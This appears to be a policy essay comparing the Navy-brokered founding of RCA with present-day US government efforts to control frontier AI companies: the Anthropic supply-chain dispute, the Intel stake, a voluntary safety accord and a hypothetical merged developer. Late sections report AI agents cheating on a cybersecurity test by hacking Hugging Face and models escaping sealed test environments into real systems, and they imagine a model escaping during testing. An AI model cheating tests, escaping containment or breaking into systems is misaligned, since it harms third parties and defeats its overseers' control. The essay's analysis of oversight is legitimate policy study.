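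RCA's share of the revenue may have been smaller. In the company's magazine, World Wide Wireless (1922), Owen Young said that he wanted to offer the cheapest possible private service and did not intend to compete with the cables for expensive traffic such as stock-exchange messages.

Transatlantic radio proved useful when the cables failed or were full. The cables had reached full capacity soon after the United States entered the war, according to a *Radio Broadcast* article on RCA's origins. In the summer of 1922, several Atlantic cables broke down for about a week. Mitchell, who managed RCA's overseas service, says in *Radio Links All Nations* that RCA then carried far more than its theoretical capacity, and that in April 1923 all the cable companies cut their transatlantic rates to match RCA's. He had reason to praise the service, but the rate cut suggests that the cable companies took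 the competition seriously.

RCA grew without replacing the cables. Western Union said in its 1928 annual report, as quoted by the Australian Press Association, that radio had increased the total volume of communication and that cable traffic had also grown wherever the cable companies controlled the terminals. By its own count, RCA sent more than 6 million words in its first full year and expected to send 145 million in 1944, according to Radio Age's *Nerve Center of 145,000,000 Words* (1944). Much of the 1944 traffic was military, but the total rose further in peacetime, to 188 million words over 84 direct circuits in 1955, according to Radio Age's *Overseas Message Volume Reaches New High*.

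The founders had less success in gaining control abroad. RCA was an equal partner in the South American consortium, which was still more than any American company had been in 1914. Howeth argues that the American chairman's veto gave RCA control, but the veto could only block decisions, and RCA had only three of the nine trustees, including the chairman, whom it appointed.

### Equipment for the Navy

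The Navy gained less as a customer. In January 1921 Hooper told Young that cooperation had been better before RCA existed. The Navy also got its rights to heterodyne reception and Armstrong's receiver circuits from Westinghouse's radio company, which was then still RCA's rival.

The agreement between General Electric and AT&T ended the deadlock over the triodes the Navy needed. The Navy built no new arc stations after the one near Bordeaux, and retired its existing arcs as suitable tube transmitters became available. But under the 1918 patent act, the Navy could probably have bought tubes without the agreement, though it might have had to compensate the patent owners later.

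### Was British Marconi about to dominate radio?

Bullard told General Electric's directors in April 1919 that selling the alternator to the Marconi companies would give Britain a monopoly of world communications. According to Young, Bullard added privately that President Wilson saw shipping, oil and communications as the foundations of international power. Britain led in shipping and the United States in oil, so radio could decide which country had the advantage. Aitken suspects that Bullard turned a vague presidential remark about protecting American interests into a "state secret" to impress Young.

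In *The Rise of Military and Corporate Control*, a chapter of *Inventing American Broadcasting*, Douglas is also sceptical of the Navy's motives. She describes its "obsession with driving the Marconi Company out of America" and attributes it partly to wartime nationalism, "even xenophobia". But she thinks naval officers had come to appreciate how good American radio technology was, so they had something real to protect.

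Aitken doubts that the danger was as great as the Navy believed. He writes that people seldom asked what British "domination" meant or whether Britain exercised it. He cites Lloyd George, the British prime minister, who pointed out that American companies held most of the transatlantic cables on long leases. In radio, the stations at Sayville and Tuckerton and Federal's station in Hawaii showed that Marconi had competitors.

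The point about leases is weaker than it looks, because the leased cables still came ashore in Britain, where censors could read or stop the messages. A navy planning for the next war had good reason to worry about that.

The scarcity of long-wave frequencies also supports the Navy's case. Each station took up so much of the usable range that only about 20 could operate worldwide, and whoever occupied a frequency first could usually keep it. With two alternators at each station, the Marconi companies' order would have equipped 12 stations. Even if each used only one frequency, they would have taken more than half of those available.

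American companies could have built long-distance stations without the alternator. A 200-kilowatt alternator was roughly equivalent to a 500-kilowatt arc, and Federal, whose patents the Navy now owned, had designed 1,000-kilowatt arcs. British Marconi could have used the alternator to become the largest company in long-distance radio, but it could not have shut the Americans out.

### How short waves overtook the alternator

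Engineers in 1919 thought only long waves could cross an ocean. Alexanderson compared them to waves on a beach, where ripples come from nearby but a long swell may have crossed the sea. RCA's alternators at Tuckerton used a wavelength of 16,800 metres, about 18 kilohertz. Such stations needed huge antennas, because an antenna had to be a substantial fraction of a wavelength long. They also needed great power, because their waves travelled along the ground and lost much of their energy to it. At Radio Central, its main station on Long Island, RCA planned 12 transmitters, each with an antenna nearly a mile and a half long on six 400-foot towers.

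Short waves could travel much further than anyone had expected, because electrically charged layers high in the atmosphere bend them back to earth. American amateurs did most to demonstrate this, in transatlantic tests in December 1921, though a British Marconi engineer had covered long distances on 100 metres the year before. In 1924 British Marconi transmitted on 32 metres from Poldhu in Cornwall, and listeners in Montreal, Buenos Aires and Sydney received the signals well. Engineers were most surprised that short waves could travel so far in daylight.

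According to Aitken, a 1-kilowatt amateur station on short waves could now match the results that RCA and Marconi had sought from 200-kilowatt transmitters. Short waves also ended the shortage of frequencies. The wavelengths between 30 and 40 metres span 2,500 kilohertz, compared with 30 kilohertz for all wavelengths above 10,000 metres.

Alternators could not easily generate such high frequencies, but triodes could. General Electric shipped its last two alternators to Brazil in 1924, and they came back as scrap three years later. Radio Central was planned to have 12 transmitters but received only two alternators.

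Within about five years, the machine that the Navy had intervened to protect was obsolete, and British Marconi was doing well without exclusive rights to it. Later in the 1920s, Time reported that Marconi already operated a transatlantic "beam" service, which sent short waves in a narrow beam, while RCA had only proposed one. The magazine also reported a rumour that Mackay, an American group of cable companies, would build a similar service for perhaps $5 million.

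RCA might have faced less competition if Daniels had signed the 1919 contract. The contract defined long waves as those that could reach at least 1,000 miles "as the art from time to time advances", so a 32-metre signal heard in Sydney would have counted as long. It would also have obliged the government, until 1945, to assign RCA ample wavelengths permanently and to limit interference with them. RCA could have used those terms to claim the best short waves as well.

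### Broadcasting

RCA's founders had planned a telegraph company, but in 1920 broadcasting began to turn radio into a consumer business. Douglas reports that when AT&T bought De Forest's remaining patents in 1917, it had no interest in broadcasting, so it let him keep the right to use his transmitters for "the distribution of music and news".

Aitken thinks the triode made this business hard for RCA to control. The alternator and the arc did what their designers expected, and only large organisations could afford them. But anyone with a good vacuum pump and the means to make light bulbs could make an acceptable receiving tube, and the public wanted millions of them. RCA could rely only on its patents. It had been founded as a defence against foreign companies, but within a few years many Americans saw it as a threat itself.

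By the end of the decade RCA also owned the country's leading broadcasting company, NBC, and the Federal Radio Commission had given powerful network stations the best frequencies. RCA influenced what Americans heard at home, which mattered to far more people than its overseas telegrams did. The Navy's intervention had helped to keep broadcasting under American control, but only by accident. The foreign-ownership limit of 1927 might have done the same without RCA, if Congress had still passed it.

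### Three alternatives in 1919

A Navy monopoly was technically possible. The Navy had run a transatlantic service during the war, and Douglas credits the "litigation-free environment" of 1917 and 1918 with great improvements in the triode. But much of that progress came from wartime spending and the suspension of patent disputes, and a peacetime monopoly would not have guaranteed either condition.

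Congress would almost certainly have refused to give the Navy permanent control of wireless. A few weeks after the House committee tabled the Navy's bill, Congress amended the naval appropriations bill to stop Daniels from buying more radio systems, and one congressman said he ought to be impeached. Government control of the Bell telephone system had raised long-distance rates by 20 per cent and produced a deficit of more than $13 million. How the Navy would have handled short waves is conjecture. It might have protected its investment in long-wave stations, but it did adopt tube transmitters, and in 1919 its officers did not want to interfere with low-power experiments.

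General Electric could instead have sold alternators to the Marconi companies on the condition that American buyers could also buy them and that British Marconi would sell its shares in American Marconi to Americans. British Marconi later bought two alternators without exclusive rights, and it sold its shares in American Marconi in September 1919. Early in the war, Hooper had told American Marconi's Edward Nally that the company should get rid of its British owners, so the demand to sell the shares would not have come as a surprise.

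Nobody offered British Marconi these terms, however, and it might have rejected them while it still hoped for an exclusive deal. The Navy also had no clear legal power to enforce them. Enforcement would have depended on General Electric, which wanted to sell its machines and might not have insisted on the terms for long.

Aitken considers a simpler case in which General Electric sells to the Marconi companies without such conditions. He thinks the world's radio network would have grown much as it did, and that the main effect of creating RCA was to put an American company in charge of the American part, though he has no great confidence in this kind of speculation. He is probably right about overseas telegraphy, because short waves would have let competitors in no matter who owned the alternators. Broadcasting is harder to judge, because American Marconi would have kept Fleming's tube patent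 until 1922, and no one knows what agreement it would have reached with AT&T.

The third possibility was to let American companies compete and limit foreign ownership by law. Federal and Westinghouse both wanted to enter long-distance radio, and Congress passed such a limit in 1927. Arc transmitters were also a practical alternative to alternators. In 1923 Cyril Elwell, who had brought the arc to America, listed 78 stations around the world with arcs of more than 25 kilowatts.

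The government had helped weaken this competition. Howeth records that in 1919 Daniels promised General Electric that Federal would not build arc transmitters for commercial use until he had decided on RCA's charter. The Navy then told Federal it could not supply a planned service to South America.

Even without that promise, a second American company would have struggled to find foreign partners, as Westinghouse did, and to attract enough traffic to support itself. In December 1921 the Navy suggested a compromise in which separate companies would serve the Atlantic, the Pacific and South America, and each could enter the others' territory as traffic grew. No one tried this plan, so there is no evidence that the companies would have chosen to compete.

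An ownership limit alone would not have solved the patent problem, so Congress would also have had to require licences on reasonable terms. Even with both measures, there would probably have been one strong company and one or two weak ones in 1919, when a single station needed hundreds of kilowatts. Short waves would have given the weaker companies a much better chance a few years later.

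## How the US government can control or partner with AI companies

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 still gives the President a version of the emergency power that Wilson used in 1917. It covers radio stations and, in a war or under threat of one, wired networks. It applies more clearly to the lines that connect data centres than to the AI models running inside them. Without a statute, the President would have even less legal basis for a seizure. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it.

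An administration that wants to influence how AI companies behave therefore has to use other laws, shares, or voluntary promises. The Trump administration turned to all three in 2025 and 2026.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the President more power over private business than section 706 does. He can make a company accept a contract that he considers necessary for national defence and fill it before its other orders. The act also lets the government demand information from firms and pay them to expand production. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them. In October 2023 President Biden used the act in an executive order to make AI developers report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

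Priority orders work best for goods that a company already sells. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject such an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not supply. An AI company could argue that its rules on how customers may use a model are terms of sale, and that a model without those rules is a different product. The government could reply that it wants the same software and that a supplier cannot decide how the armed forces use what they buy. In February 2026 the Pentagon came close to testing these arguments.

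### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had supplied the US military with AI for classified work. It did not allow customers to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked Anthropic to drop the limits, but the company refused.

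On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove the limits from Claude. It had also threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger. The first would also have compelled Anthropic to supply the military, while the second would have stopped it from doing so.

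On 3 March Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain under two separate laws, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Both laws let the Pentagon keep a risky supplier out of its own contracts and out of the work contractors do for it. The government normally applies such designations to firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

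In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on the first law, section 3252 of Title 10, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. She found no such threat and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also held that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for speaking publicly about how the government should use AI. Her permanent injunction still blocks the designation.

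The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. As Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, it covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, add unwanted functions or otherwise manipulate it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier could be a risk without meaning harm, and that Hegseth only had to show his decision was reasonable. The dissenting judge thought that this law, like the first, required malicious intent.

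Some of the evidence was weak. Steptoe says the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. Anthropic later fixed the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, send updates. The Pentagon had also skipped procedures that the law requires before excluding a supplier, but the majority called this a harmless error.

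The Pentagon reasonably worried that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cause deaths. That is a good reason not to buy Claude for combat, but a weaker one for stopping contractors from using it in other work for the department. The majority still accepted that no milder measure would be enough. Its reasoning could apply to any American company whose product has limits that the government dislikes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also raises this possibility.

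On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

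Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic has given way. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Michael objected that the company's terms ruled out weapons development and managing battlefield operations. He said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", but the same page cites a CNBC report that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after talks with the company collapsed.

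Anthropic says the exclusion lost it billions of dollars in business. But investors still put $81.3 billion into the company the day before Michael's interview, in the largest stock-market flotation on record, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper article that draws on Reuters and Al Jazeera. Procurement law lets the government refuse a company's products and keep them out of its contractors' work, but not run the company or change its models. A company with enough private customers can afford to refuse the government, but one that depended on defence contracts would find it much harder.

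### The government's stake in Intel

The government can also gain influence by buying shares. On 22 August 2025 the American chipmaker Intel announced that the government would invest $8.9 billion in it by buying 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, a stake of just under 10 per cent.

The government paid for its Intel shares with money the company was already due to receive. About $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which Congress passed to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. The other $3.2 billion came from a related programme to make secure chips for the military. The CHIPS legislation does not expressly tell the Commerce Department to buy shares, but it allows the department to make contracts, grants and "other transactions" on terms the Secretary considers appropriate. This is the most plausible legal basis for the deal. Critics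 argued that Congress had meant to subsidise factories, not to make the government a shareholder. Intel warned investors that the deal might lead to lawsuits.

Intel described the government as a passive owner. The government received no seat on the board, nor a place at its meetings like the one RCA gave the Navy, and it agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel gave up majority ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. That term discourages Intel from selling the factories that the government most wants to keep under American ownership.

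The government probably has more influence over Intel than these terms give it. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan met him at the White House, kept his job and agreed to the sale. Trump had no shares and no legal power to dismiss Tan at the time, so any pressure the demand put on Intel came from his position as president.

The method the government used with Intel would be hard to use on a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, because it depended on grants that Intel wanted and had not yet received. The Defense Production Act is a possible alternative. In July 2025 the Pentagon used it to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. But the Act's investment powers are meant for industries that cannot supply what the military needs without help, and a company that can raise $81.3 billion from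 the public would fit that description poorly.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, the company joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use it wherever the law allows.)

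The accord has four layers of control, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the wording at length. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

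The companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a government auditor nor prescribes a way to test models. The companies are to work out standards among themselves. An auditor paid by a company may hesitate to criticise it, and without a common test, companies' results are hard to compare.

The accord is also voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. The government could perhaps accuse a company of deceiving the public if it claimed controls it lacked, but it could have done that before the accord. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

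In October Trump announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy. It first told companies to report any rogue behaviour by their models and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) attributes this instruction to an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. The instruction was firmer than anything in the accord, but the accord gives the task force no means of enforcing it.

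The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for advising on how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The report is to assess biological risks, risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and the problem of keeping models under control.

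On 3 December officials met the signatories and announced the first deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists. (The White House named SpaceX among the companies instead of xAI.)

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
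| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and aim to have the independent board committee review compliance |

The deadlines make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the one for minimum standards, so the auditors may have little to audit against at first. The companies will coordinate the work through their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, according to *EUA*, in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as saying that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", though Semafor also describes the accord as nonbinding.

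### Should the government own frontier AI?

In August 2024, before any of these events, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis predicted "soft nationalization" in a paper of that name. They argued that Washington was unlikely to take over the AI companies outright, because doing so would be legally and politically difficult and might slow the companies down. They expected the government to gain control gradually instead, choosing from many smaller measures as AI became more important to national security.

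Events have partly supported Cheng and Katzke's prediction of growing government control. By December 2026 the government had threatened one AI company with compulsory orders, excluded it from military work and given the whole industry deadlines for safety controls. It had also bought part of a chipmaker. But the government has gained less control than these actions suggest. Anthropic kept its restrictions, and the accord depends on the companies' cooperation. Cheng and Katzke could fairly answer that they were describing a long process, which makes their forecast hard to refute after two years.

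In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator, 2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal criticised the idea of relying on a few lightly regulated "national champions" to keep the United States ahead of China. Companies with little competition may innovate less, and a government that depends on them has trouble bargaining with them or holding them to account. Sitaraman and Pascal wanted the government to build its own AI capacity, including computing power and models, and to regulate private AI companies somewhat like public utilities.

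The Anthropic dispute supports their point about dependence. The Pentagon relied on a private model whose owner could set conditions, and it had no public alternative. But the dispute also suggests a danger in public AI. Anthropic's refusal was a check on how the military could use Claude, and a government laboratory could not easily have refused Hegseth. Public ownership would remove the conflict, but it would not settle who should decide whether AI may be used for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

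In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier called for public AI models as a counterweight to corporate ones, and said that universities, nonprofit groups or the government could build them. He considered a model public only if it was politically accountable, which meant that its makers had to work in the open and respond to what the public wanted, and that anyone had to be able to build on the result. A secret military laboratory would fail that test even if taxpayers owned all of it. But openness is hardest to achieve for the most dangerous models, which governments also have the most reason to control.

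The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, opposes nationalization in every form, which would include partial ownership and the gradual control that Cheng and Katzke foresaw. In a 2023 paper for R Street on the existential risks of AI, Adam Thierer argued against handing advanced AI to a central authority. He warned that enforcing such a monopoly would require sweeping surveillance of everyone else's computing, and that rival countries would be unlikely to accept it.

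Thierer's argument is strong against a government monopoly, which would have to stop private companies from building competing models. It is much weaker against the public models that Schneier and the Vanderbilt paper proposed, because those would exist alongside private ones and need no ban. R Street has to rely on more ordinary objections to such models, such as that the government may spend the money badly or favour its own product.

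## Whether a state-brokered company would work for frontier AI

The government has threatened AI companies, bought shares in a chipmaker and obtained voluntary promises, but it has not helped to set up a new AI company, as the Navy helped to set up RCA in 1919 because it wanted radio under American control. A proposal to do this for frontier AI would rest on five premises, and even RCA's record supports only some of them.

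| Premise | What happened with RCA |
|---|---|
| One scarce asset gives control of the field | The alternator gave RCA an early lead, but short waves made it obsolete within about five years |
| The state has leverage over the asset's owner | Naval officers persuaded General Electric not to sell to British Marconi |
| Americans can buy out foreign influence | General Electric bought British Marconi's shares |
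| One firm can combine what rivals hold separately | Cross-licences ended the patent deadlock and also divided up the industry |
| The state can still direct the firm afterwards | The Navy could not make RCA sell tubes to all comers |

Writers on AI seem to have overlooked RCA, so applying its example to frontier AI is an inference from the history rather than a position that AI specialists have already debated. Reason's *How the Government Created RCA* compares RCA's creation with the pressure on TikTok's Chinese owner to sell to Americans. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) looks for lessons about AI in precedents from the First Bank of the United States in 1791 to the government's stake in Intel, but leaves out RCA. Brookings compares AI with the telephone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks researchers to find historical cases that show how a national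 project might absorb private developers.

### Chips, models and the scarce asset

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI to the Alexanderson alternator. Sitaraman and Pascal divide the AI supply chain into hardware, cloud infrastructure, data and models, and applications. They say that monopolies or near-monopolies make the chips and the machines that print them, and that only a few companies can afford to build large data centres with those chips. A government that controlled the chip supply could largely decide who trained the biggest models.

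Nvidia, the best-known supplier of AI chips, sells to competing developers, so merging two of those developers would not give the new company control of the chip supply. Nvidia also wants foreign customers, as General Electric did in 1919. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes how Nvidia lobbied Japan's government to generate more electricity for AI and trained government and university scientists in Saudi Arabia. Washington can limit foreign sales without creating a company by using export controls, which it has applied to chips for China since 2022.

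Control of a leading AI model is worth much less than the patents behind RCA, which let the company stop a competitor from selling a tube even if the competitor had worked out how to make it. Owning a trained model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, gives a company no right to stop a competitor from training its own model. Anyone who obtains the file can also copy it.

The lead also changes hands quickly. In the blog post *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a leading developer, writes that the top American companies overtake one another within weeks or even days. jhallard put the American lead over Chinese developers at about seven months in early 2026, and estimates that a model the government obtained by compulsion would fall behind the best commercial models within three months and might fall behind what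 hobbyists could run at home within a year.

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that models are becoming a commodity. He says open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, already match commercial ones for most tasks. His main example is R1, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 equalled or beat OpenAI's o1 at reasoning and reportedly cost under $6 million to train. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had predicted in 2024 that training a leading model would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026.

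This comparison is misleading, because Amodei was predicting the cost of future leading models and DeepSeek had matched one that already existed. The seven-month gap also suggests that open models are close behind the leaders but have not caught them. But a seven-month lead would be of little use to a new RCA, since even the alternator's five years were too short to secure the original RCA's position.

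Also, no one can be sure which resource will matter most in a few years. Grogan points out that OpenAI used less computing power for the first stage of training GPT-5, in 2025, than for GPT-4.5, because extra training at later stages brought larger gains. A government that built a company around the largest stock of chips might find, as the Navy did with long-wave stations, that engineers had discovered a cheaper way to get the same result.

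### Leverage over the developers

Naval officers had little power to compel General Electric. A Navy account in Radio Broadcast says that Owen Young questioned the officers at length and then decided it would be "unpatriotic" to go on with the Marconi sale. General Electric could also expect to profit from a new American company.

Today's officials can give AI companies orders as well as appeal to their patriotism. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Anthropic said that the order covered its own foreign employees and gave no specific details of the security concern (Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for every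 customer (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown (2026) says the department relied on export rules about foreign military intelligence, which name particular countries such as China and Russia. It adds that no one had used such grounds before to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. LBC quotes Anthropic as saying that the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

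The order shows that the government can stop a company from offering a model, at least for a few weeks. Creating a successful company requires people to cooperate for years, and AI researchers have refused to cooperate before. According to National Law Review, thousands of Google employees signed a petition in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google did not renew the contract.

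Jhallard imagines the government forcing a developer to remove a model's refusals. In this scenario, senior safety researchers resign, the company reorganises, investors start to worry about political risk, and the government ends up controlling a company that has lost its lead. Real investors have so far been less nervous, buying heavily into Anthropic's flotation during its dispute with the Pentagon. But Anthropic was resisting the government, and a company that gave in might have more trouble keeping its staff.

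The Navy also had an alternative to private companies, because it had run a transatlantic service itself. The government has no comparable experience of building frontier models. In November 2025 the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission, which uses the 17 national laboratories and federal supercomputers to speed up scientific research. The Hamiltonian Journal complains that the programme has no way of bringing in private developers' work. In *The Entropic Empire*, an essay on the June order, solitonmaths argues that Washington could easily pay for the chips and the training but would struggle to hire the researchers. A threat to compete with the companies would therefore be less credible than it was in 1919.

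### Foreign owners, rival developers and what a merger could combine

A buyout worked in 1919 because one foreign company held a controlling block of American Marconi's shares and was willing to sell. No foreign company controls the leading American AI developers in this way. Foreigners can buy shares in Anthropic now that it trades on the stock market, but the government could limit their votes, as RCA did, without merging Anthropic with another company.

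The outside companies with the most influence over these developers are American. Grogan reports that Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which also agreed to buy Amazon's chips and uses its cloud services. Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and also supplies it with computing. A limit on foreign ownership would not affect either relationship.

A buyout would also do nothing about foreign competitors. British Marconi needed stations on American soil to serve American customers, and the Navy could take those stations away. But DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish their weights, so an American company can download them and run the models on its own computers without involving an American subsidiary of the developer.

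The patent problem that justified RCA's agreements has no close equivalent in frontier AI either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can each train and sell a complete model without a licence from the others. Their advantages over one another are mostly know-how, which employees take with them when they change jobs. California law does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

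A merged company could put more chips into a single training run and bring two research teams together, but neither would guarantee a better model. Jhallard notes that Meta paid tens of millions of dollars each to hire top researchers from other developers but had not rejoined the leaders by early 2026. Developers would probably gain more from sharing what they know about dangerous model behaviour and how to prevent it, which they can do without merging.

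### Directing the company afterwards

The Navy lost its influence over RCA partly because it never obtained enforceable rights. Modern governments have shown that such rights can work. R Street, which opposes government stakes in AI companies, describes how France spent about $1.3 billion in 2015 to raise its holding in the carmaker Renault from 15 to almost 20 per cent. Helped by a law that gave long-term shareholders double votes, France then blocked a resolution from Renault's board to keep one vote per share. The Trump administration used special rights in U.S. Steel to stop it from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

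These examples weaken the objection that the state would inevitably lose control of a new RCA. They also show that a government may use its power for purposes other than the one it announced. France was protecting its own influence over Renault, and the Trump administration was protecting a plant. Neither case is evidence that officials would use a stake in an AI company to make its models safer.

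The rights attached to a government stake matter more than its size. OpenAI has offered the government 5 per cent of its shares, while Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of each leading AI company. A single share with a veto over releasing new models could let the government block far more than an ordinary 5 per cent holding would.

R Street believes that government ownership reliably leads to stagnation and political favouritism. Its own account of Airbus, which several European governments helped to found, only partly supports this. R Street blames political interference for a crisis in 2006 that put the A380 airliner more than two years behind schedule, but it concedes that Airbus built competitive aircraft and successfully challenged Boeing. State backing can produce a strong company, but RCA offers almost no evidence on whether it can produce a careful one.

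### American ownership and safe development

Admiral Bullard wanted radio to "remain in the hands of American citizens" (quoted in Merrill, *Radio Corporation of America (RCA) Origin and the Navy*). RCA achieved that, and it had no reason to consider whether its equipment might act against its owner's wishes, because a transmitter did nothing until an operator used it.

Frontier AI models can cause harm that their owners did not intend. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes two cases from 2026. OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's models escaped test environments meant to be sealed off and broke into the systems of real organisations. Both developers were American, so the nationality rules in RCA's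 articles would not have prevented either case.

The shortage of tubes for ships was the closest RCA's founders came to a safety problem, and RCA then used its control of tubes to win customers. American control did not make the company put safety ahead of its commercial interests, even when the Navy asked it to.

### A merger of two developers

Suppose Congress charters a company called American Frontier, and two leading developers merge into it. The charter copies RCA's terms. All directors and officers must be American citizens, foreigners may cast no more than 20 per cent of the votes, and a government observer may attend board meetings but not vote. A year later the company trains a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. During a test, the model escapes onto the internet and breaks into another company's computers.

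The merger has put two sets of chips, researchers and model weights under one management, and the two developers no longer race each other. But jhallard counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI among the leaders, so one or two American competitors remain, along with the Chinese developers. American Frontier's managers still have to worry that a competitor will get ahead if they delay. Employees who dislike the merger can leave and start a competitor, as former OpenAI staff did when they founded Anthropic.

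The citizenship rule stops a foreign fund from choosing the directors, but it doesn't affect who works on the model, who uses it or who might steal its weights. Congress could extend the rule to employees and customers, but the order of June 2026 suggests the harm this could do. Anthropic switched off two models for Americans as well as foreigners, and the order applied to foreign employees, many of whom had helped to build the technology, as solitonmaths points out. A rule about nationality also would not have kept American Frontier's model inside its test environment.

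The observer hears about the escape if the managers report it to the board. The evidence is in test logs and training records, which engineers read but directors normally do not. If the managers describe the incident as minor, the observer has no way to check. If they report it fully, the observer can warn officials in Washington but cannot delay the model's release. Officials would have to use powers they already hold over companies without observers.

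A stronger charter could fix some of this by giving the observer the right to see any record and question any employee, and by giving a regulator the power to stop a release. But Congress could impose those terms on the two developers without merging them, and on their competitors too.

### For and against a single company

The argument for a merger is stronger if the merger includes every leading American developer. The combined company could delay a model for more testing without losing customers to a domestic competitor. Officials would have one set of records to inspect and one management to hold responsible. If one team found a dangerous fault, the company could correct it in all its models instead of leaving other developers to discover it themselves.

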